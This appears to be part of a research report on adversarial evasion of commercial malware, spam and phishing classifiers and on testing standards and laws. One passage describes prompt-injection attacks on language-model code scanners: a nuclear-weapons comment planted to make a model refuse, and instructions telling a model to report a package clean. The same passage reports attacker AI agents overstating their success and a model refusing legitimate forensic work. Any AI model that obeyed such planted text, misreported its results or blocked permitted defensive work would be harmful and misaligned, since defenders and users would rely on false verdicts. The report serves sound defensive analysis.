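Academics and security companies have attacked commercial products without the vendors' help, so their results don't depend on what vendors choose to disclose. The results are still hard to interpret, because an outsider usually sees only the product's final verdict on a file and seldom knows whether a classifier, a signature or something else produced it. Researchers also tend to publish the attacks that worked, so the published cases can show that a particular product was weak at a particular time, but not how common such weaknesses are.

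### Four antivirus products and two research models

Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge*, compared four commercial antivirus products (labelled AV1 to AV4) with two classifiers the team had trained. These were an n-gram model, which looks for short byte sequences, and MalConv, a neural network that reads the whole file. The team avoided products advertised as mainly powered by machine learning. The four probably used some classifiers, but outsiders couldn't tell how much the products relied on them.

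In the main test, the team made up to ten random changes to each of 1,000 malicious files, stopping once the file got past the detector. The changes, such as renaming a section, were of a kind that leaves a program working. In another test, they packed files with UPX, a common tool that compresses a program, which hides most of its contents until it runs.

| System | Benign files wrongly flagged | Malware detected, unaltered | Evasions among 1,000 files | Malware detected, packed |
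|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV1 | 5.7% | 99.5% | 783 | 60.8% |
| AV2 | 0.6% | 64.9% | Not stated | 56.5% |
| AV3 | 1.5% | 80.5% | 130 | 57.6% |
| AV4 | about 6% | 91.9% | 215 | 95.2% |
| N-gram model | 7.9% | 98.7% | 3 | 95.0% |
| MalConv | 9.3% | 97.2% | 20 | 92.2% |

A customer who compared only detection rates on unaltered malware would have chosen AV1, which missed most of the altered files. AV3 looks the most robust of the products, since its 130 evasions are about 16% of the files it would have detected unaltered, against about 79% for AV1. But AV3 also missed about a fifth of the malware before anyone altered it.

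The two research classifiers did far better than any product, but at false positive rates too high for a commercial product. Flagging so many files makes evasion harder, but it doesn't fully explain the gap, because AV1 wrongly flagged 5.7% of benign files and still did badly. The products were also at a disadvantage because the team had switched off any cloud feature that might upload the team's files, which left AV1 to AV4 with less protection than a customer would normally get.

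Random changes are also a weak attack. A later attack program, MAB-Malware, searches for changes that evade detection and can target MalConv. Its developers reported evasion rates of 74% to 97% against open-source classifiers, according to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*. In the packing test, the n-gram model still detected 95% of the packed malware, but it also flagged about a quarter of the packed benign files, apparently because most of the packed files in its training data were malicious.

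The last test reversed the usual attack by using a published tool to hide malicious code in 13,560 benign programs. Detection rates hardly changed for three of the products and both classifiers. AV4's rate rose by 22 percentage points, though it still missed most of the infected files. Fleshman and colleagues suspected that its vendor had developed a defence against this particular tool. If they were right, by 2018 at least one vendor was responding to published attacks.

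### Cylance, 2019

The clearest attack on a product's classifier came from Skylight, an Australian security firm. In July 2019 it reported a way to bypass CylancePROTECT, an endpoint product that used a neural network to classify programs. Skylight found that the product seemed to favour files associated with a certain video game, and that adding text from the game to malware often made the classifier label it safe.

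Reports differ on how often the Cylance bypass worked. SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* says it worked for over 83% of 384 malicious files. SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution by masking malware with video game* gives almost 90% for the same number of files, and says it worked for all of the ten most common malware programs of May 2019. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), from the CERT Coordination Center, a US body that publishes warnings about software flaws, gives about 85% and adds that Cylance got 50% in its own tests. Even at 50%, an unskilled attacker could disguise a file without rewriting it.

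Cylance replied that the bypass was not universal because it defeated only one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. That is a fair point about the product, but the defeated component was the classifier. Three days after Skylight's announcement, Cylance had a fix that added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when some features counted for too much, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

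Cylance called the problem "fully remediated". CERT/CC expected the fix to stop the text Skylight had used, but thought the remaining features would "almost certainly" still let attackers evade the classifier. It based this on neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence about files. Kaspersky later provided some evidence in 2021, when it attacked a network similar to the model in its own product.

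CERT/CC also advised security vendors to test their machine-learning tools with public attack libraries such as CleverHans and Foolbox. Eykholt and colleagues point out that most such libraries were designed for images and text, so a vendor that tested only with them might still have missed Skylight's bypass.

### Proofpoint, 2019

The Proofpoint attack was possible because the company's Email Protection product wrote its spam scores into email headers. An attacker could collect those scores, train a copy of the classifier on them, and use the copy to learn what kind of email would score well. NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists the flaw in versions up to September 2019.

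Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) disputes that this mattered much in practice. The classifier detected spam, not malware, and the copied score was an intermediate value that the product didn't use directly for blocking. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers also had a newer engine that adjusted its scoring for each recipient in real time. The company rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10, or low severity.

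These are plausible reasons why fewer disguised emails would reach an inbox, but the response doesn't include the number that did. Proofpoint recommended a setting that keeps outsiders from seeing the scores in bounce messages, the automatic replies to mail sent to nonexistent addresses. Customers could also remove the scores from the headers, and Proofpoint said this would not make the product less effective. Someone writing a threat model for this classifier would probably have questioned whether outsiders should be able to see its scores.

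### Phishing filters, 2020

In *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers*, Lei, Chen and colleagues (2020) attacked the phishing page filter that Google deployed in Chrome and that Firefox also used. The filter checked a webpage against 2,130 rules based on 995 features, such as the words on the page and where its links led. Each matching rule raised or lowered the page's score. Because the filter ran on the user's computer, outsiders could work out many of its rules.

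The team simulated three attackers. One knew the rules and their weights, one knew only the rules, and the third knew neither but could submit pages and see their scores. All three evaded the filter every time, in less than a second per page on average. The altered pages still worked and looked the same to a visitor, which the team checked by comparing images. Google retrained the filter daily on recent data, but this had evidently not made it hard to evade.

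Lei and colleagues tried altered pages on TrafficLight, a browser add-on from the security company Bitdefender, to see whether the attack would work on a product whose design was secret. Up to 81.25% of the pages got past it. They didn't need TrafficLight's scores because this was a transfer attack. However, they couldn't confirm which part of TrafficLight the pages had fooled, whereas the Google result applies to a known classifier.

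They also proposed a defence called Pelican, which compares the structure of a new page with that of recently detected phishing pages. It caught all 915 altered pages in their test, but they had made those pages to fool Google's filter. An attacker who knew about Pelican would also try to change the page's structure.

### Attacks transferred to VirusTotal

Researchers who can't attack a closed product directly often alter files to evade an open classifier and then scan them on VirusTotal. Eykholt and colleagues did this in 2023 with the 38 files that lowered average detection from 82% to 58%. Results varied widely between products. The lowest detection rate for the altered files was 6%, compared with 50% for the originals, while the highest was 91%, about the same as before. One anonymous product's rate fell from 100% to 91%, and another's from 100% to 56%.

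Packing was one of the changes the IBM team allowed. In the 2018 comparison, packing alone lowered AV1's detection rate by almost 39 points. Some of the drop on VirusTotal could therefore come from packed files that no longer matched a signature.

In May 2026, *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* gave a more favourable picture of the leading products. Its researchers ran five attack programs on tens of thousands of malicious files. They disguised 98% of the files that the 2018 EMBER classifier had originally detected in one collection, and 92% in another. They then scanned the altered files on VirusTotal and looked separately at ten products that the testing organisation AV-TEST had labelled top products. Most of the ten resisted well and a few did less well, while some of the other products on VirusTotal were highly vulnerable.

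EMBER was easy to evade, since it detected only 42% of the files in the first collection before anyone altered them. The EMBER2024 classifier detected 97.6% of the same files and was much harder to evade. The high evasion rates that many academic papers report against the older model are therefore a poor guide to how the same attacks would do against a leading product.

How well the leading products resist evasion also depends on the attack. The 2026 paper reviews earlier work, including a program called AMG that learned to evade EMBER 54% of the time but evaded the products on VirusTotal only 2.3% of the time on average. When AMG chose its changes at random instead, it evaded those products almost 12% of the time, so what it had learned against EMBER did not help against them. The developers of MalwareTotal, another attack program, reported evading two top-rated commercial products 93% and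 99% of the time, compared with 17% and 15% for an older method. A vendor that tested with the older method could have concluded that its product was fairly robust.

VirusTotal is an imperfect substitute for the products that customers install. Vendors may configure their VirusTotal versions differently, for example without the cloud service that runs suspicious files and observes their behaviour. The installed product might therefore catch a file that the VirusTotal version misses. The VirusTotal version could also be stricter, in which case the scan would overstate the customer's protection.

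The 2026 team didn't check that the altered files still worked, either, so its evasion rates may include broken ones.

### What attackers did in 2026

Criminals can run tests similar to the researchers'. The intruder mentioned earlier, whose AI agents produced more than 70 evasion techniques, had built a laboratory to test them. According to Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection*, the laboratory included a virtual machine with no endpoint product, as a control. This would have let the attacker check whether a payload worked when nothing blocked it, a check the 2026 academic study left out.

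In a malware lab that Sophos uncovered, AI agents read security companies' research blogs, extracted techniques and tested them, and a person reviewed the results. Most attempts failed at first. After several rounds, the agents reported that nearly all the techniques worked, but the recorded output didn't necessarily support this. Rafe Pilling, Sophos' director of threat intelligence, suspected that the language models had made up some of the success, according to Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion*. The number of techniques therefore doesn't measure how often they evaded the products.

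In the laboratory, the attacker targeted whole endpoint products, aiming for payloads that would survive sandboxes, antivirus scans and behavioural monitoring. The payloads combined encryption with unusual ways of starting a program. Encryption might well get a file past a static classifier, but Sophos' account doesn't show the attacker measuring or exploiting a classifier's score.

A second case from 2026 involves a different kind of model. The Slovak security company ESET found a malicious script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, had used against a target in Ukraine. The script contained a comment that asked for help with making a nuclear weapon but had no effect when the script ran. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker and believes it was meant to make a language model refuse to continue before it read the malicious code. ESET doesn't report that the trick worked.

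Cisco's threat research group, Talos, describes a "safety penalty" in which language models' safeguards block legitimate defensive work. In July 2026, for instance, the main cloud model that Hugging Face was using refused to analyse forensic data during a breach.

GuardBreaker targets a different kind of model than the earlier attacks did, and it tries to prevent a verdict rather than obtain a wrong one. ESET also mentions a case closer to evasion, in which attackers put instructions in a software package telling any model that read it to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean. A language model that decides whether code is safe is doing a classifier's job, so a vendor that uses one should test it against planted instructions too. The vendor should also decide what happens when the model gives no answer, since a product that treats no answer as "clean" would let GuardBreaker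 succeed.

ESET's vice president for AI, Juraj Janosik, made a similar point in Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety guardrails*. He said security technology improves when companies combine its layers thoughtfully and test it rigorously "against real adversarial behaviour". He was describing good practice in general and did not say how ESET tests its own classifiers.

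### What an attack reveals about a vendor's testing

When an outsider gets past a classifier with a simple method, a basic robustness test should have caught the weakness. The Cylance bypass is the best example. Two years earlier, at the 2017 Black Hat conference, researchers had presented attacks that append content to malware. Cylance could evidently test for the problem itself, since it reported its 50% figure within two weeks of Skylight's announcement. It had probably either never run such a test before or run one too weak to find the problem.

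Other possible explanations are that the company tested with different text, or that it knew about the weakness and relied on the product's other components to catch the malware. A bypass is also evidence about only one version, so it can't show whether the vendor began testing properly afterwards.

We learn much less from a failed attack than from a successful one. The 2018 n-gram model let through only three of 1,000 altered files, although nobody had hardened it against attack. It was robust to those changes as a by-product of how it worked. A commercial product might resist an attack for similar reasons, because a signature happened to match, or because the attack was poor.

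Some invented numbers show how lopsided the evidence can be. Suppose half of all vendors test their classifiers, and a crude attack succeeds against 10% of untested products and 3% of tested ones. If the attack succeeds against a product, the chance that its vendor tests falls from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.03) ÷ (0.5 × 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 23%

If the attack fails, the chance rises only to 52%. A failure would be more informative if the attack beat most untested products. The leading products' resistance in the 2026 study is therefore encouraging for their customers, but very little evidence that the vendors ran robustness tests.

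### Licence terms and missing names

Outside researchers could give customers more useful results if they could name the products they tested. Fleshman and colleagues couldn't, because the products' licences barred them from doing so in any published comparison. They also say that similar restrictions prevented them from using VirusTotal. Nobody outside the team, except perhaps the vendor, knows which product missed 783 of 1,000 altered files, so customers couldn't avoid it and its vendor had little commercial reason to fix it.

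Other researchers choose not to name vendors. The 2026 team anonymised them because it didn't intend to compare products and because the versions on VirusTotal may differ from the ones customers buy. This is fair to the vendors, but without names, a later team can't check whether a weak product has improved.

In the cases above, Skylight named Cylance, and Lei and colleagues named Google and Bitdefender, so restrictive licence terms don't stop all outside testing. Such terms probably deter universities and large companies most, since their lawyers read the licence before the research begins.

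A licence is a contract, so a vendor may be able to sue a researcher for breaking it even if the research is not a crime. A government promise not to prosecute good-faith researchers would not remove that risk. Researchers would need either the vendor's permission or a law that made licence terms forbidding the research unenforceable against them.

Researchers face practical obstacles as well as legal ones. Fleshman and colleagues couldn't obtain old versions of the products, so they couldn't compare releases. They also couldn't afford the VirusTotal licence they needed to check when each file first appeared and exclude malware the vendors had already seen. Lei and colleagues tried other anti-phishing tools besides TrafficLight but couldn't collect the verdicts automatically. Attack programs are also hard to share. IBM published its toolkit without the malware experiments, partly because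 mishandled samples could do harm, and MalwareTotal's code is available only on request.

One reason for this caution is that the criminals in the Sophos case took ideas from research published by companies such as Kaspersky and Palo Alto Networks. They also had little reason to respect a licence. Sophos noticed them because their test machine appeared in a customer's account and set off alerts.

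### Bounties and disclosure

Many software companies pay bounties to outsiders who report security flaws. A bounty could fund robustness testing and give researchers permission to do it, but only if its rules count a missed detection as a flaw. When Microsoft launched a bounty for Defender, Eckert (2023) announced for the company that it would start with the public interfaces that other software uses to communicate with Defender for Endpoint, and would later cover more products. Microsoft lists the same interfaces in the programme's scope.

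Security Affairs' *Microsoft launched its new Microsoft Defender Bounty Program* lists the kinds of flaw that qualified at launch, including those that let an attacker run code on a server or gain access to another customer's data, and several common web application weaknesses. The list doesn't include getting malware past a classifier. A researcher who could do that reliably would have had no obvious claim to a reward, so one who needed the income would have looked for a web flaw instead.

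Microsoft could reasonably object to paying for every missed file, because every antivirus product misses some new malware and anyone with a packing tool could produce more. A bounty could instead reward only a general method, such as one that disguises most of a set of malicious files chosen by the vendor while leaving them working. Skylight's method might have met that standard. But while a vendor can usually fix the fault described in a classic bug report, it may not be able to block a general method without retraining the model and losing some detections.

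This difference also makes it unclear how a researcher should report an evasion. The Proofpoint flaw got a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, the public catalogue that companies use to track what they must fix. The Cylance bypass, which let through actual malware, didn't get one. CERT/CC issued a warning about the bypass but left every part of the severity score blank. It described the flaw as an instance of a broad weakness in machine learning for which it expected no easy solution.

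The standard severity score is poorly suited to these attacks. It measures how far a flaw exposes secret information, lets someone tamper with data, or stops a system from working. Proofpoint's 3.7 reflects only a small leak of information, not unwanted email reaching an inbox. When a classifier misses malware, all three kinds of harm can follow, but only after the malware runs.

Skylight went public before Cylance had a chance to release a fix, although it withheld some details to prevent abuse. The announcement put customers at some risk for at least three days, but it got a faster response than many private reports do. The outsider who fooled Magika in 2024 posted an example on the project's public page, as its developers had invited people to do. Most commercial vendors, at least in the cases described here, don't invite such reports about their classifiers, and each researcher has to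 decide alone whom to tell and how long to wait.

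## Whether product tests, standards and laws require it

So far, none of the main product tests, standards or laws requires vendors to test the robustness of an ordinary malware classifier, though a few come close. Such a requirement could come from the laboratories that test the leading security products every year, the standards bodies that advise AI developers, or the governments that regulate AI and software. Vendors would then have to run the tests even if they published nothing about them.

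### Disguised attacks in the laboratory

AV-Comparatives' *Advanced Threat Protection Test 2025* (2025) comes close to testing classifiers against attackers. In September and October 2025, the Austrian laboratory ran the same 15 attacks against six business products. In each attack, a program or script tried to open a channel for the attacker to control the computer. The testers had encrypted or encoded the malicious code, and some of the programs also removed the hooks that endpoint products place in other software to observe it. A product earned a point for each attack in which the attacker never got a stable channel.

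The laboratory also recorded when each product stopped the attack:

| Product | Blocked, of 15 | Before the file ran | As it started | After it started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | 15 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| ESET | 15 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| CrowdStrike | 15 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| Avast | 13 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Kaspersky | 13 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| NetSecurity | 9 | 1 | 8 | 0 |

The third column doesn't show how well static classifiers alone resist disguised malware, because signatures also work before a file runs and the laboratory doesn't report which component blocked it. The laboratory also doesn't report whether each product would have caught the same code undisguised, so nobody can calculate an attack success rate.

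The attacks weren't adaptive either, because the testers prepared them in advance and ran the same ones on every product. AV-Comparatives says it would take countermeasures if a product adapted its protection to the test environment, but these would keep the product from recognising the test rather than search for its weak points.

Fifteen attacks are a small sample even for measuring protection. A product that misses 18% of all attacks of this kind would still block all 15 about one time in 20 (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05). The vendors also chose their own settings. CrowdStrike turned its protection up to the maximum, "Extra Aggressive", while NetSecurity kept its defaults. None of the products blocked harmless actions in the laboratory's false-alarm check, but a customer with different software and settings could get a different result.

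AV-Comparatives' larger tests cover more of an intrusion. *Toughest Test Yet* (AV-Comparatives, 2026) reports on 50 attack scenarios, running from a phishing email to data theft, that the laboratory used against 14 products. Eleven products reached the 92% needed for the top certificate. The laboratory built some of its tools with the help of AI, which may make them harder for the products to recognize but doesn't make the attacks adaptive. In another test, AV-Comparatives (2026) set the products to detect attacks without blocking them, ran a 14-stage intrusion, and checked whether each stage produced an alert or only a record that an analyst would have to find.

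The laboratory doesn't name the products that failed either of these 2026 tests, so vendors can enter without much risk of embarrassment, and customers can't tell whether a product missing from the list of certificates failed or never entered.

AV-TEST, a German laboratory, describes a similar test of ten attacks, including ransomware that hides in seemingly harmless processes. Its regular certification gives up to six points each for protection, performance and usability (mostly a measure of false alarms), but has no separate score for robustness.

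SE Labs, a British laboratory, is running a newer programme called PIVOT. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that its testers have been imitating known attack groups since July 2026 and will publish the results in January 2027. Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos are taking part. The testers follow each attack to the end, so they can distinguish a product that stopped the intruder from one that only raised an alert. *Major cyber security vendors support new testing model* (Solicitors Journal, 2026) adds that SE Labs will rank the products and assess how much information they give defenders.

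PIVOT does well on outside checking because SE Labs will give its evidence to analysts at the research firms Gartner and Forrester, who can examine it and add their own interpretation. Vendors will also see their results before publication, which should help them fix weaknesses. But SE Labs has not announced that it will measure the classifiers separately, and a tester who faithfully imitates a known group of attackers can't freely target a particular classifier's weaknesses.

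A laboratory could add an adaptive test to its existing ones. It could take 15 malicious files that every product detects and allow an attack program 500 attempts to disguise each one, for a total of 7,500 attempts per product. At five seconds per attempt, the figure Ponte and colleagues used for their pipeline, one machine would need about 10 hours per product. If testers also had to run each file to confirm that it worked, and this took a minute, the test would take about five days, or less with several machines. The products would end up facing different files, but the comparison would be fair because each attacker would have the same number of attempts. The laboratory would have to automate the work, however, and AV-Comparatives carried out its 2025 test entirely by hand.

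### MITRE's open-book test

MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations have been the best-known test of endpoint products for large companies. Trifiletti's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* describes how MITRE's staff study public reports about a group of attackers, design a realistic intrusion based on its methods, and write the tools to carry it out. Vendors volunteer their products. In the most recent published round, MITRE (2025) imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group known for tricking employees and exploiting cloud systems, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state espionage group.

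For each step, MITRE records whether the product reported it and how useful the report was. MITRE gives no overall scores or rankings, so claims of full coverage, such as Microsoft's for the 2023 round, depend on someone else's calculation, usually the vendor's. *EDR und XDR*, an article in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator, points out that one step could produce several detections in 2021, so dividing detections by steps could give more than 100%.

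The same article calls the evaluation an open-book test. MITRE names the attacker group months in advance, so vendors can configure their products for it. They can also change the configuration during the test, and MITRE simply marks the detections that followed a change. Brook Chelmo, who works in marketing for the security company Exabeam, describes a "MITRE Mode" with settings that no customer would use in normal operation.

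This is almost the reverse of an adaptive attack, because the vendor learns about the attack and changes the defence. The exercise is still useful, because customers face known groups, and a vendor that can't detect one after months of preparation has a serious problem. But a good result doesn't indicate how the product would do against an attacker who had spent those months preparing for it.

### The vendors that left

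Eleven vendors took part in the 2025 round: Acronis, AhnLab, CrowdStrike, Cyberani, Cybereason, Cynet, ESET, Sophos, Trend Micro, WatchGuard and WithSecure. Techzine reports 30 participants for 2022, 29 for 2023 (Poireault reports 30) and 19 for 2024. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks publicly withdrew from the 2025 round.

All three gave much the same reason, that they wanted to focus on other work. Selvaraj (2025), in *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*, said that staying out would let Microsoft concentrate on product innovation and its Secure Future Initiative, an internal security programme. SentinelOne (2025) wanted its engineers to work on other priorities. Palo Alto Networks (2025) said it was changing the focus of its engineering and testing resources, after claiming complete detection without delays or configuration changes in the previous two rounds.

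Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) reports less flattering explanations. MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, agreed that taking part uses a lot of resources, but also said his team tries to make the test harder every year and doesn't always "get the balance quite right". A forum where vendors had helped set the test's objectives had also lapsed. Igal Gofman, an engineering director at CrowdStrike, which took part that year, called the evaluations "vendor theater", in which companies spend heavily on publicity instead of security.

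Palo Alto Networks has continued to take part in independent testing. It earned certificates in both of AV-Comparatives' 2026 tests and joined PIVOT. Microsoft and SentinelOne are not on AV-Comparatives' lists of certified products or on PIVOT's list. They may still have taken part, because PIVOT's list covers only vendors that had publicly confirmed their participation, and AV-Comparatives doesn't name the products that fail.

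The withdrawals suggest that it would be hard to recruit vendors for an adaptive test, since several of the largest skipped one that lets them prepare for months. They aren't evidence about robustness testing, because MITRE never measured it. MITRE has since set up an advisory council and planned to bring back the forum. At least one vendor, Field Effect (2026), has signed up for the next round and says it won't adjust its product to the scenario.

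### A standard for the testers

The laboratories have their own standard, from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body. AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) sets out how testers and vendors should behave towards each other. An earlier draft, *Testing Protocol Standards for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2017), explains that this means what information they should exchange and how. AMTSO says it wrote the standard to make testing fair for vendors and transparent for customers.

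A laboratory can therefore follow the AMTSO standard without running adaptive attacks. Fair procedures still matter whatever the laboratory measures, and vendors have good reason to want to know which version of their product it tested and to challenge mistakes. But a customer can learn from a test's compliance only how the laboratory treated the vendors, and almost nothing about how hard it attacked their products.

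According to its *Documents* page, AMTSO publishes guidance on evaluating anti-malware products, which members from both the security and testing industries approve. An agreed method of testing classifiers would fit naturally in that guidance. Without one, the laboratories' results would be as hard to compare as the vendors' own.

### Recommendations for AI developers

Guidance on AI security deals with evasion and poisoning much more directly. MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, which is modelled on the ATT&CK catalogue of ordinary intrusions. Its case studies include the attacks on Cylance and Proofpoint, and an exercise in which researchers at Palo Alto Networks altered web traffic to evade a neural network that detects communication between malware and its operators.

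A vendor could use ATLAS to check that its threat model leaves out nothing obvious. The catalogue names attacks and suggests ways to reduce the risk, but it doesn't set a pass mark or require anyone to run a test. ATLAS is easy to confuse with ATT&CK because MITRE produces both. A vendor that has done well in an ATT&CK Evaluation has not been through an ATLAS test, because there isn't one.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, describes a history of failed defences that is a good argument for adaptive testing, but the taxonomy too is voluntary.

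ETSI, a European standards body, has stricter baseline requirements for securing AI, which use the word "shall" for their main provisions. Developers must test the models and systems they release as part of a security assessment and repeat the assessment after a major update. ETSI first published the requirements as a technical specification in 2025 and then as the European standard EN 304 223. They follow a voluntary code of practice that the UK government published in January 2025. Both documents cover AI systems in general, so they can apply to a security product that contains a neural network.

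These requirements come close to two of the criteria for standard practice, testing before release and testing again when the model changes. But a vendor that retrains its model every night could argue that each version is a minor update and never needs retesting. The requirements also don't specify a test method, so a vendor might satisfy them with a penetration test and a few old adversarial examples. "Shall" applies only to companies that claim to follow the standard or whose customers write it into a contract.

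The German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) introduces developers to evasion, poisoning and attacks that extract information from a model in its short guide *AI Security Concerns in a Nutshell* (2023). Its AIC4 criteria for auditing AI cloud services (2021) include a section on security and robustness. A provider that seeks an audit under AIC4 has to assess its exposure to such attacks regularly, test its models and document its countermeasures.

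AIC4 therefore comes closer to an outside check of robustness than any of the laboratories' published tests. But it is also voluntary, and it was written for cloud services, so it would fit a cloud-based email filter better than a model that runs on the customer's computer.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns some of this advice into law. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Developers must take measures, "where appropriate", against data poisoning and adversarial examples ("inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake").

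Article 15 doesn't specify how to test for these attacks. Article 9 requires developers to test a high-risk system before putting it on the market, using metrics and thresholds they set in advance. Together, the two articles come close to requiring that a system pass a robustness test before release. A developer that set a limit of 5% for the evasion rate and then measured 40% would have trouble justifying the release. But the developer chooses the metric and the attack, so the Act doesn't clearly require testing against an adaptive attack.

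These duties don't apply to most security classifiers, because most aren't high-risk. The Act treats an AI system as high-risk in two main situations. The first is when the system is a product that other EU safety laws regulate, such as a machine or a medical device, or a safety component of one. The second is when it has a use listed in Annex III, such as biometrics, hiring, credit scoring, policing or the operation of critical infrastructure. Annex III doesn't list detecting malware, spam or phishing.

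Recitals 54 and 55 are each narrower than an exemption for cybersecurity, which is how people sometimes describe them. Recitals explain a law and help courts interpret it, but don't create duties themselves. Under recital 54, biometric systems, such as face recognition, should not count as high-risk if they are used solely to enable cybersecurity and the protection of personal data. AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure is high-risk, but under recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components.

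The word "solely" in recital 55 could matter for products that do more than cybersecurity. If a water company's classifier only raises alerts about intruders on its network, the recital points clearly away from high-risk status. If the same system also decides when to shut down a pump to prevent flooding, its vendor might have to comply with Article 15. Products that look for disloyal employees might also be high-risk, because Annex III covers some systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. An ordinary antivirus classifier neither controls equipment nor evaluates workers.

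Even the developers that Article 15 covers don't have to comply with it yet. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as the National Law Review reported that month. Some companies may be testing now to prepare for these duties.

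### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, does specifically cover antivirus software. It regulates the security of "products with digital elements", meaning most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Annex III lists two classes of products that need closer checks. Class I includes "software that searches for, removes, or quarantines malicious software". Class II, which is stricter, includes firewalls and intrusion detection and prevention systems.

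The class determines who checks the product. The maker of a Class I product can assess its own compliance if it fully applies the relevant European standards. Otherwise, it needs an outside assessment. The maker of a Class II product always needs either an outside assessment or a suitable European security certificate. A network monitor could therefore face a stricter check than an antivirus program, even if both contain similar classifiers.

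The assessor checks the security of the product itself. The product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale. It must also receive security updates, protect its data and limit the ways an attacker can get in. The maker has to test the product's security regularly and fix the vulnerabilities it finds. These rules clearly apply if a malformed file can crash an antivirus program or take control of it. They set no minimum detection rate, and they don't mention evasion of a malware classifier.

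A lawyer could still argue that a reliable way around a classifier is a vulnerability. The Act defines the term broadly, as a weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and Skylight's Cylance bypass arguably fits that definition. CERT/CC handled the bypass as a vulnerability in 2019, and the Proofpoint weakness got a CVE number.

If the argument covered every missed file, no vendor could legally sell an antivirus product. A more reasonable reading would count a file as evidence of a vulnerability only if it revealed a general method of disguise, as a bounty programme might. Until an authority or a court adopts that reading, it is safer to conclude that the Act covers flaws in the software and probably not how well it detects malware. The Act's main duties start in December 2027, but the duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities began in September 2026, so vendors may soon have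 to decide whether to report a bypass that criminals are using.

The Act also covers cloud processing that the maker designed and that the product needs for one of its functions, so a vendor couldn't avoid the Act just by moving the model off the customer's computer. An online email service with no product to install is more likely to fall outside it.

European standards bodies could partly address this by including detection under attack in the technical standards for antivirus software. Vendors would have a strong reason to follow such a standard, because following it would let them assess their own Class I products. The standard would have to specify the attack carefully, or vendors would usually choose the test that is easiest to pass.

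### Government buyers

A government can require robustness tests in its contracts without passing a new law. The usual US and UK rules don't do this. They mostly require organisations to have malware protection and keep it running.

The standard US contract clause on basic safeguards requires federal contractors to protect their systems from malicious code, update that protection and scan their systems periodically. NIST's catalogue of security controls for federal systems, SP 800-53, includes an optional test of malware protection, in which an agency introduces harmless test code and checks that the product detects and reports it. This would reveal that the antivirus was switched off, but any working product should pass.

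US rules can be strict about security products for reasons unrelated to how well they resist evasion. Congress, for example, barred federal agencies from using Kaspersky's products because of concerns about Russian influence.

The White House budget office issued separate rules for buying AI in April 2025, in memorandum M-25-22. The office asks agencies to plan for testing and monitoring, but the rules exclude common commercial products that merely have AI embedded in them, such as word processors. Whether an antivirus program counts as such a product is debatable. Even if it doesn't, the memorandum does not specifically require testing a malware classifier with adaptive attacks.

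The UK government requires suppliers to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate for some contracts, particularly those involving sensitive or personal information. A supplier that relies on anti-malware software has to keep it updated and configure it to stop malware from running. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor checks the protection with test files. The scheme certifies the organisation that uses the software, so the vendor doesn't have to show how its classifier was tested.

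An individual agency could ask for more, and some may do so in unpublished contracts. The five survey questions for vendors would work just as well in a tender, and a large buyer could ask to see the test reports in confidence.

The table compares these instruments. "Binding" means that ignoring the instrument can break a law or a contract.

| Instrument | Binding | Covers security classifiers | Requires adaptive testing |
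|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Comparatives and AV-TEST attack tests | No | Only within the whole product | None described |
| SE Labs PIVOT | No | Only within the whole product | None announced |
| MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations | No | Only within the whole product | No |
| AMTSO protocol standard | Only for testers that adopt it | Covers the conduct of product tests | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | No | Yes | No |
| NIST taxonomy | No | Yes | No |
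| ETSI EN 304 223 and the UK code | No, unless a contract adopts them | Yes, as part of an AI system | No, but they require security testing |
| BSI AIC4 criteria | No, unless a contract adopts them | Yes, in AI cloud services | Robustness tests, method largely open |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, from December 2027 at the earliest | Generally not | No method specified |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, mostly from December 2027 | Covers the product, probably not its detection quality | No |
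| US clause on basic safeguards | Yes, for contractors | Requires malware protection, not a test of the classifier | No |
| UK Cyber Essentials | Yes, for some government contracts | Requires malware protection, not a test of the classifier | No |

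## Barriers inside vendors and in the market

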